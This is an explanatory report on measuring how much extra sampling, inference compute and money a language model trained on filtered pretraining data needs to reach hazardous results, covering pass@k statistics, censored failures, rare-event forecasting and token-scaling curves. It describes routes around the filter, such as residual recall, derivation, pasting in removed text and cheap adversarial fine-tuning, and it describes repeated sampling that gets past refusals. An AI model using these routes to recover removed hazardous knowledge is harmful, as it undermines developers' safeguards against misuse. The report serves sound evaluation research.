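# Measuring How Much More Inference, Time and Retrying a Filtered AI Model Needs to Reach Hazardous Results

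## What does it mean to make a hazardous result costlier to reach?

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure in which a developer removes text on a hazardous subject, such as biological weapons, from a language model's training data, in the hope that the model cannot pass on facts it never read. The model can still arrive at those facts by reasoning, by luck, or because someone gives it the missing text. The protection is therefore the added cost of reaching the result, meaning how many more tries and how much more computing, money and skilled work a person needs to get it from a filtered model than from an ordinary one.

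A language model learns how probable each token is in a sequence, as *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) explains. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model predicts the next token over a huge body of text, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, after each batch of errors. Most of the information a model holds about chemistry or French comes from this stage.

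A computer gets an answer from the finished model by running it on the question to obtain a probability for every possible next token, drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating these steps with the longer text. This process, called sampling, is random, so the same question can get a wrong answer on one run and a right one on the next. Each independent run on a task is called an attempt.

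Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes the computation used for pretraining from the computation used to run the model afterwards, known as inference compute. The developer pays for pretraining before release, while whoever runs the model pays for inference. They can spend more on inference by letting the model reason at length before it answers, making more attempts, or connecting it to search and other tools. A filter determines what the model reads in pretraining, but the user still decides how much to spend on inference.

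### How a filter removes text

Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so programs filter them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers, then used a simple text search to look for those terms in every document. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the pretraining text, were kept. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained to sort text into two classes, which estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted knowledge and rejected those above a set threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computation as training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms.

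In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used only a classifier and varied its threshold. An aggressive setting removed more hazardous text, and the main damage was to ordinary chemistry and biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered more finely by hiding single tokens from the learning process, so a harmless article loses only its few offending words.

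All of these methods let some hazardous material through. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists classification errors, the many languages of the internet and the fact that harm depends on context among the reasons. Hazardous and benign knowledge also share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, according to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), and keyword rules cannot separate them. A narrow filter therefore leaves most of the neighbouring science in place, and broadening it removes useful science.

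### Four routes to a removed result

Residual recall draws on text that the filter missed. For example, Rathi and Radford recount that people could get basic French out of GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English pages, because a few of those pages contained stray French phrases. Such traces may give the right continuation only a small probability, but someone who samples often enough will still see it now and then.

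Derivation means working out the result from knowledge that the filter didn't remove. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that researchers further trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and named cities. The model then identified the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning. That case is easy because a few distances are enough to determine a location. Many laboratory facts can't be worked out this way because somebody had to observe them. A model can also derive a result while answering, by writing out a long chain of steps, and the inference budget then limits the chain's length.

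Multiple-choice tests make it easy to guess right answers without any knowledge. WMDP-Bio, a benchmark that much of this research relies on, consists of about 1,200 four-choice questions that subject experts wrote about harmless biology bordering on hazardous biology. Blind guessing scores 25 percent on it, and a high score shows background knowledge, which falls far short of the ability to carry out anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. Retries make the problem worse, because ten independent blind guesses at a four-choice question include the right answer about 94 percent of the time. But this helps the guesser only if they can tell which guess is right.

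A user can supply the information that filtering removed by pasting a document into the prompt or giving the model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this with an open-book test, putting a passage with the answer in the prompt, and their filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A user who has the model's weights can also train it further on the removed subject, which researchers call adversarial fine-tuning. This is mainly possible with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

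Retries help most when a model is recalling or guessing an answer, since each run is another chance to get it right, and long reasoning helps most when the model has to derive the answer. When someone supplies the text, the model needs few extra tokens to use it. Most of the time and money then goes into finding the right page or, for fine-tuning, collecting the data and renting the processors. This distinction is slightly less clear with search tools, because a model that finds its own documents uses inference tokens to search.

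### Why the question is one of price

A language model gives almost every next token a probability above zero. Unless the sampling program cuts off the unlikely tokens, a filtered model will in principle produce any given text if someone samples for long enough. Every model can then produce the text, and a tester who reports that one cannot has only stopped sampling before it did.

Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 99 percent chance of seeing no success, and may well report that the model lacks the ability. A user who makes 5,000 attempts with the same model has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success, so the two can reach opposite conclusions because of the number of attempts they made.

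The people who build filters mostly accept this framing. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account from EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, distinguishes tamper-resistance from tamper-robustness. The group aims only for tamper-resistance. It does not expect a filter to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes that resistance will be enough against people who have little data. A forum post, *on excluding dangerous information from training*, likewise describes the barrier as "significant know-how, money and time".

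### The units of cost

Researchers measure the resources needed to reach a hazardous result in attempts, tokens, money, running time and human hours. Each measure leaves something out. An attempt may be a one-line answer or a day of work by a model with tools. Tokens measure length better, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Money accounts for that difference, but it also varies with the price of processors. A hundred attempts run in parallel finish about as soon as one, so running time can fall while the money spent stays the same. Human hours include writing prompts, gathering documents and checking which answers are right, and this work does not get cheaper when processors do.

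The O'Brien filter shows how different an attack's cost can look when measured in different units. The researchers attacked their own models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two processors. From this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that a single run costs about $50 and concluded that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100, assuming a suitable dataset is already available. The dataset used in the attack came from the makers of WMDP, who spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests together. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting comparable material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require much expert input. The money needed to undo the filter therefore depends heavily on whether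 the attacker already has the data.

The smaller figure, $50, is the cost of the attack as the researchers ran it. Full recovery may cost more, because EleutherAI reports that the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one after that training.

Multipliers need the same scrutiny. Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown for their largest filtered model, meaning that an unfiltered model could match its performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the pretraining computation. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report a factor of more than 20, also on medical text, but they count fine-tuning tokens and compare a filter plus active suppression of the subject during pretraining with a filter alone. Neither figure measures how many more attempts or inference tokens a user would need. The plain cost multiplier does, because it is the budget a filtered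 model needs for a given success rate divided by the budget an unfiltered one needs for the same rate.

### Twins and proxy tasks

That division requires a second model, an unfiltered twin with the same design and length of training as the filtered model but different data. Without it, a low score might mean that the filter worked or only that the model is small. Maiwald and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, a model of genomes whose developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Another team fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its worrying abilities. Because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could tell how much ability the filter had removed.

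Filtering shrinks the training data, so researchers have to make up the difference to keep the twins alike. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of documents so that both models trained on the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the data for their filtered models so that they reached the same 550 billion tokens as the twin. Each pair also requires at least two pretraining runs, which partly explains why the published twins are small. O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion weights, and Rathi and Radford's largest have 1.8 billion.

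Small models are one reason this research uses proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that stand in for hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford say they could not afford models large enough to show any actual dangerous ability. Instead, they removed medicine and tried to keep the rest of biology, a boundary about as awkward as the one between hazardous and harmless knowledge. The other reason is that work on proxies is easier to publish. EleutherAI notes that it could be fairly open about its data and results because the knowledge in WMDP-Bio is not itself unsafe. But while a proxy can show that a filter makes facts harder to recall, a real project would also require planning, troubleshooting and laboratory skill, which a filter may affect more or less than it affects a quiz score.

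### The dispute over filtering

Filtering is already common practice. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists it among five safeguards in current use. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it is acceptable to release a model's weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

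O'Brien and colleagues call filtering training data a promising layer of defence, to be used alongside others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes curating and filtering training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but warns that it does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

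Building on that warning, sceptics argue that models increasingly do their own research, so what a model remembers matters less each year, and a capable one will search for whatever the filter took out. If the facts are not online, a strong enough reasoner may work them out again, as people once did. Sceptics also argue that a filter broad enough to prevent this would remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be of little use to scientists. Chen and colleagues measured a modest effect, a fall from 33.7 to 30.8 percent on a test where random guessing would score 25. This fits the worry that narrow filters do little, though it comes from one threshold on one model.

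O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. This argument holds better for a trained biologist than for a novice, who may find the right paper but not understand it. Their open-book test is also easier for the model than a real search, because the test supplies exactly the right passage, while a real search returns a lot of irrelevant text.

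The early twin studies provide very little evidence about the effect of reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues tested base models on single questions, Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice tests with a few worked examples in the prompt, and Rathi and Radford used even smaller models. The sceptics are concerned about a large model that reasons at length, uses tools and tries again after each failure, and none of these three studies gave a filtered model that kind of budget.

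## How are retries counted, and what if none succeeds?

The simplest way to use more inference with a filtered model is to run it again on the same task. To measure how much retrying helps, a tester needs to know how likely a single attempt is to succeed. For a filtered model, that probability may be hard to estimate because it is so small that the tester never sees a success.

### One task, many attempts

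Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so a failure changes nothing about the next try. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The average number of attempts up to the first success, E, follows from a short argument. The user always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the user is back at the start. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. A budget of 1/p attempts is not a safe one, because for small p it brings a success only about 63 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, (1 − p)^k has to fall to 0.05, and this takes about 3/p attempts. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p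 when p is small.)

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 percent, then 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success and 299 give a 95 percent chance, while the average number needed for a first success is 100. Two correct figures for "attempts needed" on the same task can therefore differ by a factor of four.

Real attempts are not always independent. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the formula does not cover methods in which a model learns from its failures, for example by repairing code after seeing the error message. In those cases p can rise from one try to the next. Attempts can also share a cause of failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, describe an extreme case in which a hidden condition, fixed at the start,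 makes all attempts succeed or all fail, so retrying adds nothing. A badly worded prompt could have nearly this effect, so a thousand failures with one prompt are good evidence about that prompt but weaker evidence about the model.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited sample

The tester doesn't know p in advance, but might estimate it by making n attempts, counting c successes, and putting c/n into the formula. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), this consistently underestimates pass@k. Because (1 − p)^k flattens out as p grows, underestimating p raises the computed chance of failure by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it, so the errors do not cancel.

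The paper uses an estimator without this bias:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts, chosen from the n on record, that contain only failures. For example, suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts and the tester wants pass@5. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 attempts out of 20, and 8,568 of them contain neither success. The estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.45, while the simple formula gives 0.41 using the observed success rate of 0.1.

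The estimator only works when k is no larger than n, so it can't estimate pass@100 from 20 attempts. It is less noisy when n is well above k, and *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) relies on this in a version for graded answers.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator on a large scale, making 10,000 attempts per problem on school mathematics, harder mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, and 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The share of problems solved at least once kept rising with more attempts. On the software faults, one model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43 percent. On the harder mathematics, a model with only 160 million weights went from 0.27 percent with one attempt to 57 percent with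 10,000. Some of that 57 percent is probably luck, since the benchmark checks only the final answer and a model can guess many answers in 10,000 tries.

The one exception was the Pythia family, which includes that tiny model. All eight Pythia models failed every programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data held too little code. If so, Pythia is an accidental example of what a filter is meant to do, because retrying did not make up for the missing data. They could not confirm this without an otherwise identical model trained on more code.

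### Why an average success rate misleads

A filter may not affect all of a benchmark's tasks equally. Suppose an unfiltered twin solves every task with probability p = 0.2 per attempt. A uniform filter halves p on every task, while a patchy filter reduces p to 0 on half of the tasks and leaves it at 0.2 on the rest. Both filtered models average 10 percent on single attempts, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them. With 20 attempts per task, the uniformly filtered model solves about 88 percent of the tasks, the patchily filtered one about 49 percent, and the twin nearly 99 percent.

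With more attempts, the uniformly filtered model's success rate rises to almost 100 percent, while the other model's stays at 50 percent. Real filters are probably somewhat patchy, because stray documents get through on some facts and not on others. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that, in general, a mean pass rate does not show how success probabilities vary across tasks. It also stresses that a task's difficulty depends on the model and the grader, so researchers can't assume that the spread of success probabilities they measured on one model holds for another.

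The average number of attempts is an even worse summary. It is 10 under the uniform filter. Under the patchy filter it is 5 on half of the tasks and infinite on the rest, so the overall average is infinite. In practice the tester stops at some limit, and each task still unsolved then is a censored result, meaning that only a lower bound on the attempts it needs is known. Suppose that four tasks take 3, 8, 20 and 60 attempts and a fifth is unsolved after 100. Leaving out the fifth gives an average of about 23, which ignores the task on which the filter worked best. Counting it as 100 gives 38, which is too low by an unknown amount. The median is 20 however many attempts the fifth task would have taken, which is why testers report medians along with the number of censored results. If more than half of the tasks are unsolved, the median is known only to be more than 100.

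On real benchmarks the success probabilities usually spread out over a wide range, and this gives the average curve a different shape from the curve of any single task. With p = 0.1, going from 10 attempts to 100 cuts the chance of failure from 35 percent to about 0.003 percent. Averages over whole benchmarks improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that most of them roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the shortfall by the same factor. (Their formula is log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b, where coverage is the share of problems solved and a and b are fitted constants. It fits some of their curves poorly, especially on formal proofs.)

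Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. They tested the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and leading commercial models on 159 harmful requests that the models normally refuse. On each item, the failure rate fell exponentially with repeated attempts, as the simple formula predicts. But a small share of items had extremely low success probabilities, and these dominated the average once the easier items had succeeded. The team proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the number of items with success probability p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. If b is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the average failure rate. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law because every request succeeded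 within the budget, leaving no group of very hard items to slow the decline.

Nearly all the information about large budgets therefore comes from the hardest tasks, where a tester with a small budget sees no successes.

### Recognising a right answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so it assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is correct. This is reasonable for a formal proof, which a program can check, but much less so for an answer about chemistry, where best-of-n is the more realistic measure. In best-of-n, a scorer, often another language model, rates n answers and the user keeps the highest-rated one, so the result depends on the scorer as well as on the model.

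The gap between the two measures can be large. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by one model from 100 to 10,000 on the harder mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. They then tried to pick out the right answers without an answer key, by taking the most common answer, the one a scoring model rated highest, or a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. Voting can't find a right answer that is rare, because it picks the most common one.

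Some users have a checker that accepts or rejects each answer separately. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes this from ranking. More attempts can make up for a checker that rejects some right answers, but not for one that accepts wrong ones. The table uses an invented checker that accepts every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones, and assumes the user keeps the first answer it accepts. It compares pass@k with the chance that this user ends up with a right answer, for an unfiltered model with p = 5 percent and a filtered one with p = 0.5 percent.

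| Attempts | Unfiltered: pass@k | Unfiltered: user gets a right answer | Filtered: pass@k | Filtered: user gets a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% | 39% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 51% | 99% | 9% |

Measured by pass@k, the filtered model catches up if the user makes about ten times as many attempts. With the faulty checker it never catches up, because its right answers are so rare that wrong ones make up 91 percent of what the checker accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the ceiling on the share of accepted answers that are right as pT / (pT + (1 − p)F), where p is the share of the model's answers that are right, T is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones it accepts. Checking every answer several times and taking the majority verdict can lower this ceiling.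 In the paper's example, it falls from 56 to 50 percent because 60 percent of the wrong answers pass the checker on most calls.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They had models of varying strength write short programs, used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which accepted programs worked. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For some weak models, an accepted program was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o. The team also assigned a value to each right program and a penalty to each wrong one. The best number of attempts was then often below 10, even if computing was free, because the problems that need many attempts are the ones on which wrong programs pass the checker.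 When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the value of a right one, it was sometimes best not to use a weak model at all.

A filtered model may be in a similar position to these weak models on the filtered subject. If so, pass@k understates the protection, and the cost multiplier for a user with a poor checker may be infinite. But the effect in this study came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests, and a user with better tests could gain more from retrying. Pass@k also leaves out the work of checking answers.

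### What a run of failures rules out

If a filtered model fails all n attempts at a task, its chance of success per attempt, p, may still be above zero. By the usual convention, the tester rules out every value of p that would make n straight failures less than 5 percent likely. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

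After 128 failures, p could still be as high as 2.3 percent. At that rate, 100 further attempts would produce at least one success about 90 percent of the time. The failures are also compatible with a p of zero, so 90 percent is a worst case. A tester needs about 2,840 failures in a row to promise that a user's next 100 attempts have at most a 10 percent chance of any success. In general, a promise with this 10 percent limit takes about 28 times as many failures as the number of future attempts it covers.

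Spreading the attempts over many tasks doesn't solve the problem. If a model makes 10 attempts on each of 100 tasks and all 1,000 fail, the average p is below about 0.3 percent. But each task has only 10 failures, so p on any one task could still be as high as 26 percent. A user who needs only one result might happen to want one from a task where p is that high.

For tasks with several steps, the meaning of a run of failures also depends on how much progress each failure erases. Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided a programming task into four milestones and started two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models ten times at each one, with the earlier milestones already complete. Every run failed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed these results to calculate how many tries, each at a single milestone, a user could make before the chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5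 percent confidence. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but 10 if the model keeps the milestones it has passed.

The two figures are so far apart because a model that has to start again after a failure needs four successes in a row, while a model that saves its work needs only four in total. Saving intermediate work is easy on a computer, so the smaller figure often seems more realistic. Both figures rest on two assumptions that this kind of test can't check: that there is no other route to the goal, and that the starting points prepared by the testers are at least as favourable as the ones a model would reach by itself.

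### Estimating success rates too low to observe

Researchers have three main ways to estimate a success rate too low to measure by counting successes. They can extend a fitted curve to larger budgets, give credit for partial progress, or calculate the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

The most common way to extend a curve is to plot the logarithm of the success rate against the logarithm of the number of attempts and continue the straight line. Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in this method. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. The true curve may not be a power law. It may also be steep over the first attempts and shallower over many, in which case a test with few attempts measures only the steep part and the forecast overestimates how much retrying raises the success rate.

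Their alternative assumes that success probabilities across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, and finds the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most likely. This approach, called a beta-binomial fit, treats a task with no successes in ten attempts as evidence that p is small, without forcing it to be zero. For each new attempt, the program picks a task with the fewest successes so far, because easy tasks provide little information about large budgets.

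To test the method, they used records of 10,000 attempts on each of 100 to 200 problems from three sets, covering programming, mathematics and harmful requests. They hid most of the attempts and predicted pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts. The beta-binomial predictions were the most accurate. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100 percent. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the success rates into bins before fitting a curve, consistently underestimated pass@k at large budgets. Underestimating pass@k for a filtered model would make the filter look stronger than it is.

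Even the best of these methods can mislead when applied to filters, because a beta distribution can't represent a group of tasks with a success rate of exactly zero. Its forecast for pass@k therefore always approaches 100 percent as k grows, which would be wrong by half for the patchy filter described above. A limited sample can't show whether the unsolved tasks have p = 0 or p = 0.00001, so the forecast depends on the assumed curve, not the data. Kazdan and colleagues could not test their method on success rates below about 1 in 10,000 because their records can't resolve lower rates. If a model never succeeds on any task, as with Pythia on the contest problems, the method has no successes from which to estimate the curve.

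Partial credit is useful when a task has natural stages. If a model passes each of four milestones one time in ten, it completes all four about once in 10,000 runs. A tester would need tens of thousands of full runs to measure that rate directly, but could instead divide a few hundred runs among the milestones, estimate the pass rate for each, and multiply the four rates.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared such estimates with the true success rates on ten tasks that the models could sometimes solve. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs from each milestone. When they gave credit only to full runs that passed every milestone in the set order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval on one task. When they judged only the final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval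 on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low because the models had found routes that the testers hadn't planned for. This is a serious weakness in tests of filtered models, since a filter may block the expected route but leave others open.

The same study examined expert best-of-N, a method in which a human expert guides the model. (It is largely unrelated to the best-of-n described above.) At each step the expert reads several possible continuations, ordered by how probable the model finds them, and picks the first useful one. The tester then estimates a success probability from how far down the list the expert had to go. The calculation multiplies the estimate by at most one half at every step, even where almost any continuation would work, so ten easy steps bring it below one in a thousand. The estimates were far too low on all the tasks and had little relation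 to the true rates.

The third approach calculates the chance of a specific answer instead of counting retries. A program feeds the model a question followed by the correct answer and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. The product is the chance that the model would write exactly that answer, and one pass through the model is enough to calculate it, even if the chance is one in a billion. This requires the model's weights or a service that reveals the token probabilities.

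Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict a model's behavior across many prompts. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 kinds of harmful information and calculated how likely each prompt was to produce a fixed target answer. Some prompts work far better than others, so the risk depends mostly on the few most effective ones. The team fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample to show how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000.

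The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of using only the top ten. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety than ones that are too high, because they give false reassurance. The tests did not cover attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's replies, and they went at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample.

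The fixed target answer is another weakness, because a model can express the same fact in many ways and the calculation counts only one. Jones and colleagues addressed this in a smaller experiment by sampling whole answers and looking for a keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, but this version again requires repeated sampling, which takes a lot of computation when successes are rare.

Other researchers have tried to estimate the probabilities of still rarer events. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a small model produce a particular token. Searching for inputs that lead to the token, and then correcting for the search, worked better than extrapolating from the numbers inside the model, and both worked better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper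 Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) is closer to Jones and colleagues' work because it estimates the risk for each prompt and then forecasts the worst case among untried prompts.

Answer probabilities allow a comparison between a filtered model and its twin even when both fail every attempt. If the twin gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand and the filtered model one in a million, the filtered model needs about a thousand times as many attempts to produce it. This holds only when the model answers without reasoning first. A model that reasons may reach the same answer through many different chains of thought, and its chance of success is a sum over all of them, which no single pass can calculate. The method therefore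 suits recall best, and it could badly underestimate a filtered model that can work the answer out.

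## How are tokens, running time and money counted?

A filtered model may need longer attempts as well as more of them, so researchers also count the tokens a model uses. They plot its success rate against that count to get an inference-scaling curve.

### Building the curve

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues plotted such curves at AISI for up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks. They did not compare filtered models with otherwise identical unfiltered ones, so their study is useful here mainly for its method.

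The team tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For two more benchmarks, both on hacking, the team reused AISI's earlier results from ten models on one and five on the other. Every model made five independent runs per task. On the five main benchmarks, each model did this both with a program telling it whether each answer was right and with only a note that its answer had been saved.

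Each run had a cap of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The count covers all the text the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. No model in the study could hold that much text at once, so when a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the program replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. If three or more answers in a row meant the same thing, the program ended the run early.

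To draw the curve, the team recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. On a task with only right and wrong answers, this is the count at the first right answer. In symbols:

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = [S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)] / N

Here t is a token budget, s_i is the best score in run i, κ_i is the token count at which run i first reached that score, and N is the number of runs. S(t) is the height of the curve at budget t.

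Suppose a model makes five runs at one task with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three runs find the answer, after 200,000, 900,000 and 4 million tokens, and two reach the cap without finding it. The curve is at zero up to 200,000 tokens, then 20 percent up to 900,000, 40 percent up to 4 million, and 60 percent from there to the cap. The two failures are censored results, so the curve is unknown beyond 10 million tokens.

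One set of long runs also gives the success rate at every smaller budget, so the tester doesn't have to repeat the experiment with different caps. This assumes that a model works the same way whatever its cap, but a model that knew its limit might pace itself differently.

The curve cannot fall, because a run counts as a success once the model gives a right answer, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. A user would benefit from the earlier answer only if they could recognise that it was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on the medical benchmark, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

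### What larger budgets bought

The team compared each model's success rate at the cap with its rate at the largest budget other evaluators commonly use. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert questions from many subjects. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of repairs to real software, and HealthBench of medical conversations that a program marks against doctors' criteria. The table pools runs with and without feedback. Its last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.

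| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Increase in budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 1 |
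| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 | 0.1 |

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam gained about 12 points each, while HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro gained almost nothing. On HealthBench, 625 times the usual budget made hardly any difference, so more tokens don't help there, at least with this method. The SWE-Bench Pro result is weaker evidence because the budget less than doubled. Terminal-Bench improved nearly as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath, but it looks flat in the fifth column because its budget rose only 1.4-fold.

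Even the large gains are rough averages. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the reported spread is about as large as the gain, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the result on HealthBench. The models may lack the medical knowledge, the marking program may have missed improvements, or the general-purpose setup may have suited the task badly. If the models do lack the knowledge, HealthBench resembles what filter builders hope to achieve, a subject on which extra tokens improve results very little.

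To decide whether a curve has flattened by the time it reaches the cap, the team calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Here y is the success rate in percent, and g is how many points a tenfold increase would add if the curve kept its latest slope. The team treats a curve as flat if g is below 1. Because log10(2) is about 0.3, a flat curve gained less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. By this test, all six models were still improving at the cap on Terminal-Bench, as were all ten on a set of 71 short hacking challenges. On HealthBench, all six curves had flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens.

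One or two runs can decide the result of the test. With five runs on each of 12 FrontierMath problems, a model has 60 runs per condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and makes g about 5.5. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two such successes out of 500 runs are enough to make a curve count as rising.

The rule that ends a run when the model keeps repeating its answer can also flatten a curve. Without feedback, this rule ended between 92 and 100 percent of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro before the model had used all its tokens. Those runs can't add successes at larger budgets, although a different prompt might have led the model to try other answers.

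The level at which a curve flattens matters as much as whether it flattens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the curves of both the oldest and the newest model flattened within 100 million tokens. The oldest seems to have been stuck at a low level, while the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high one.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

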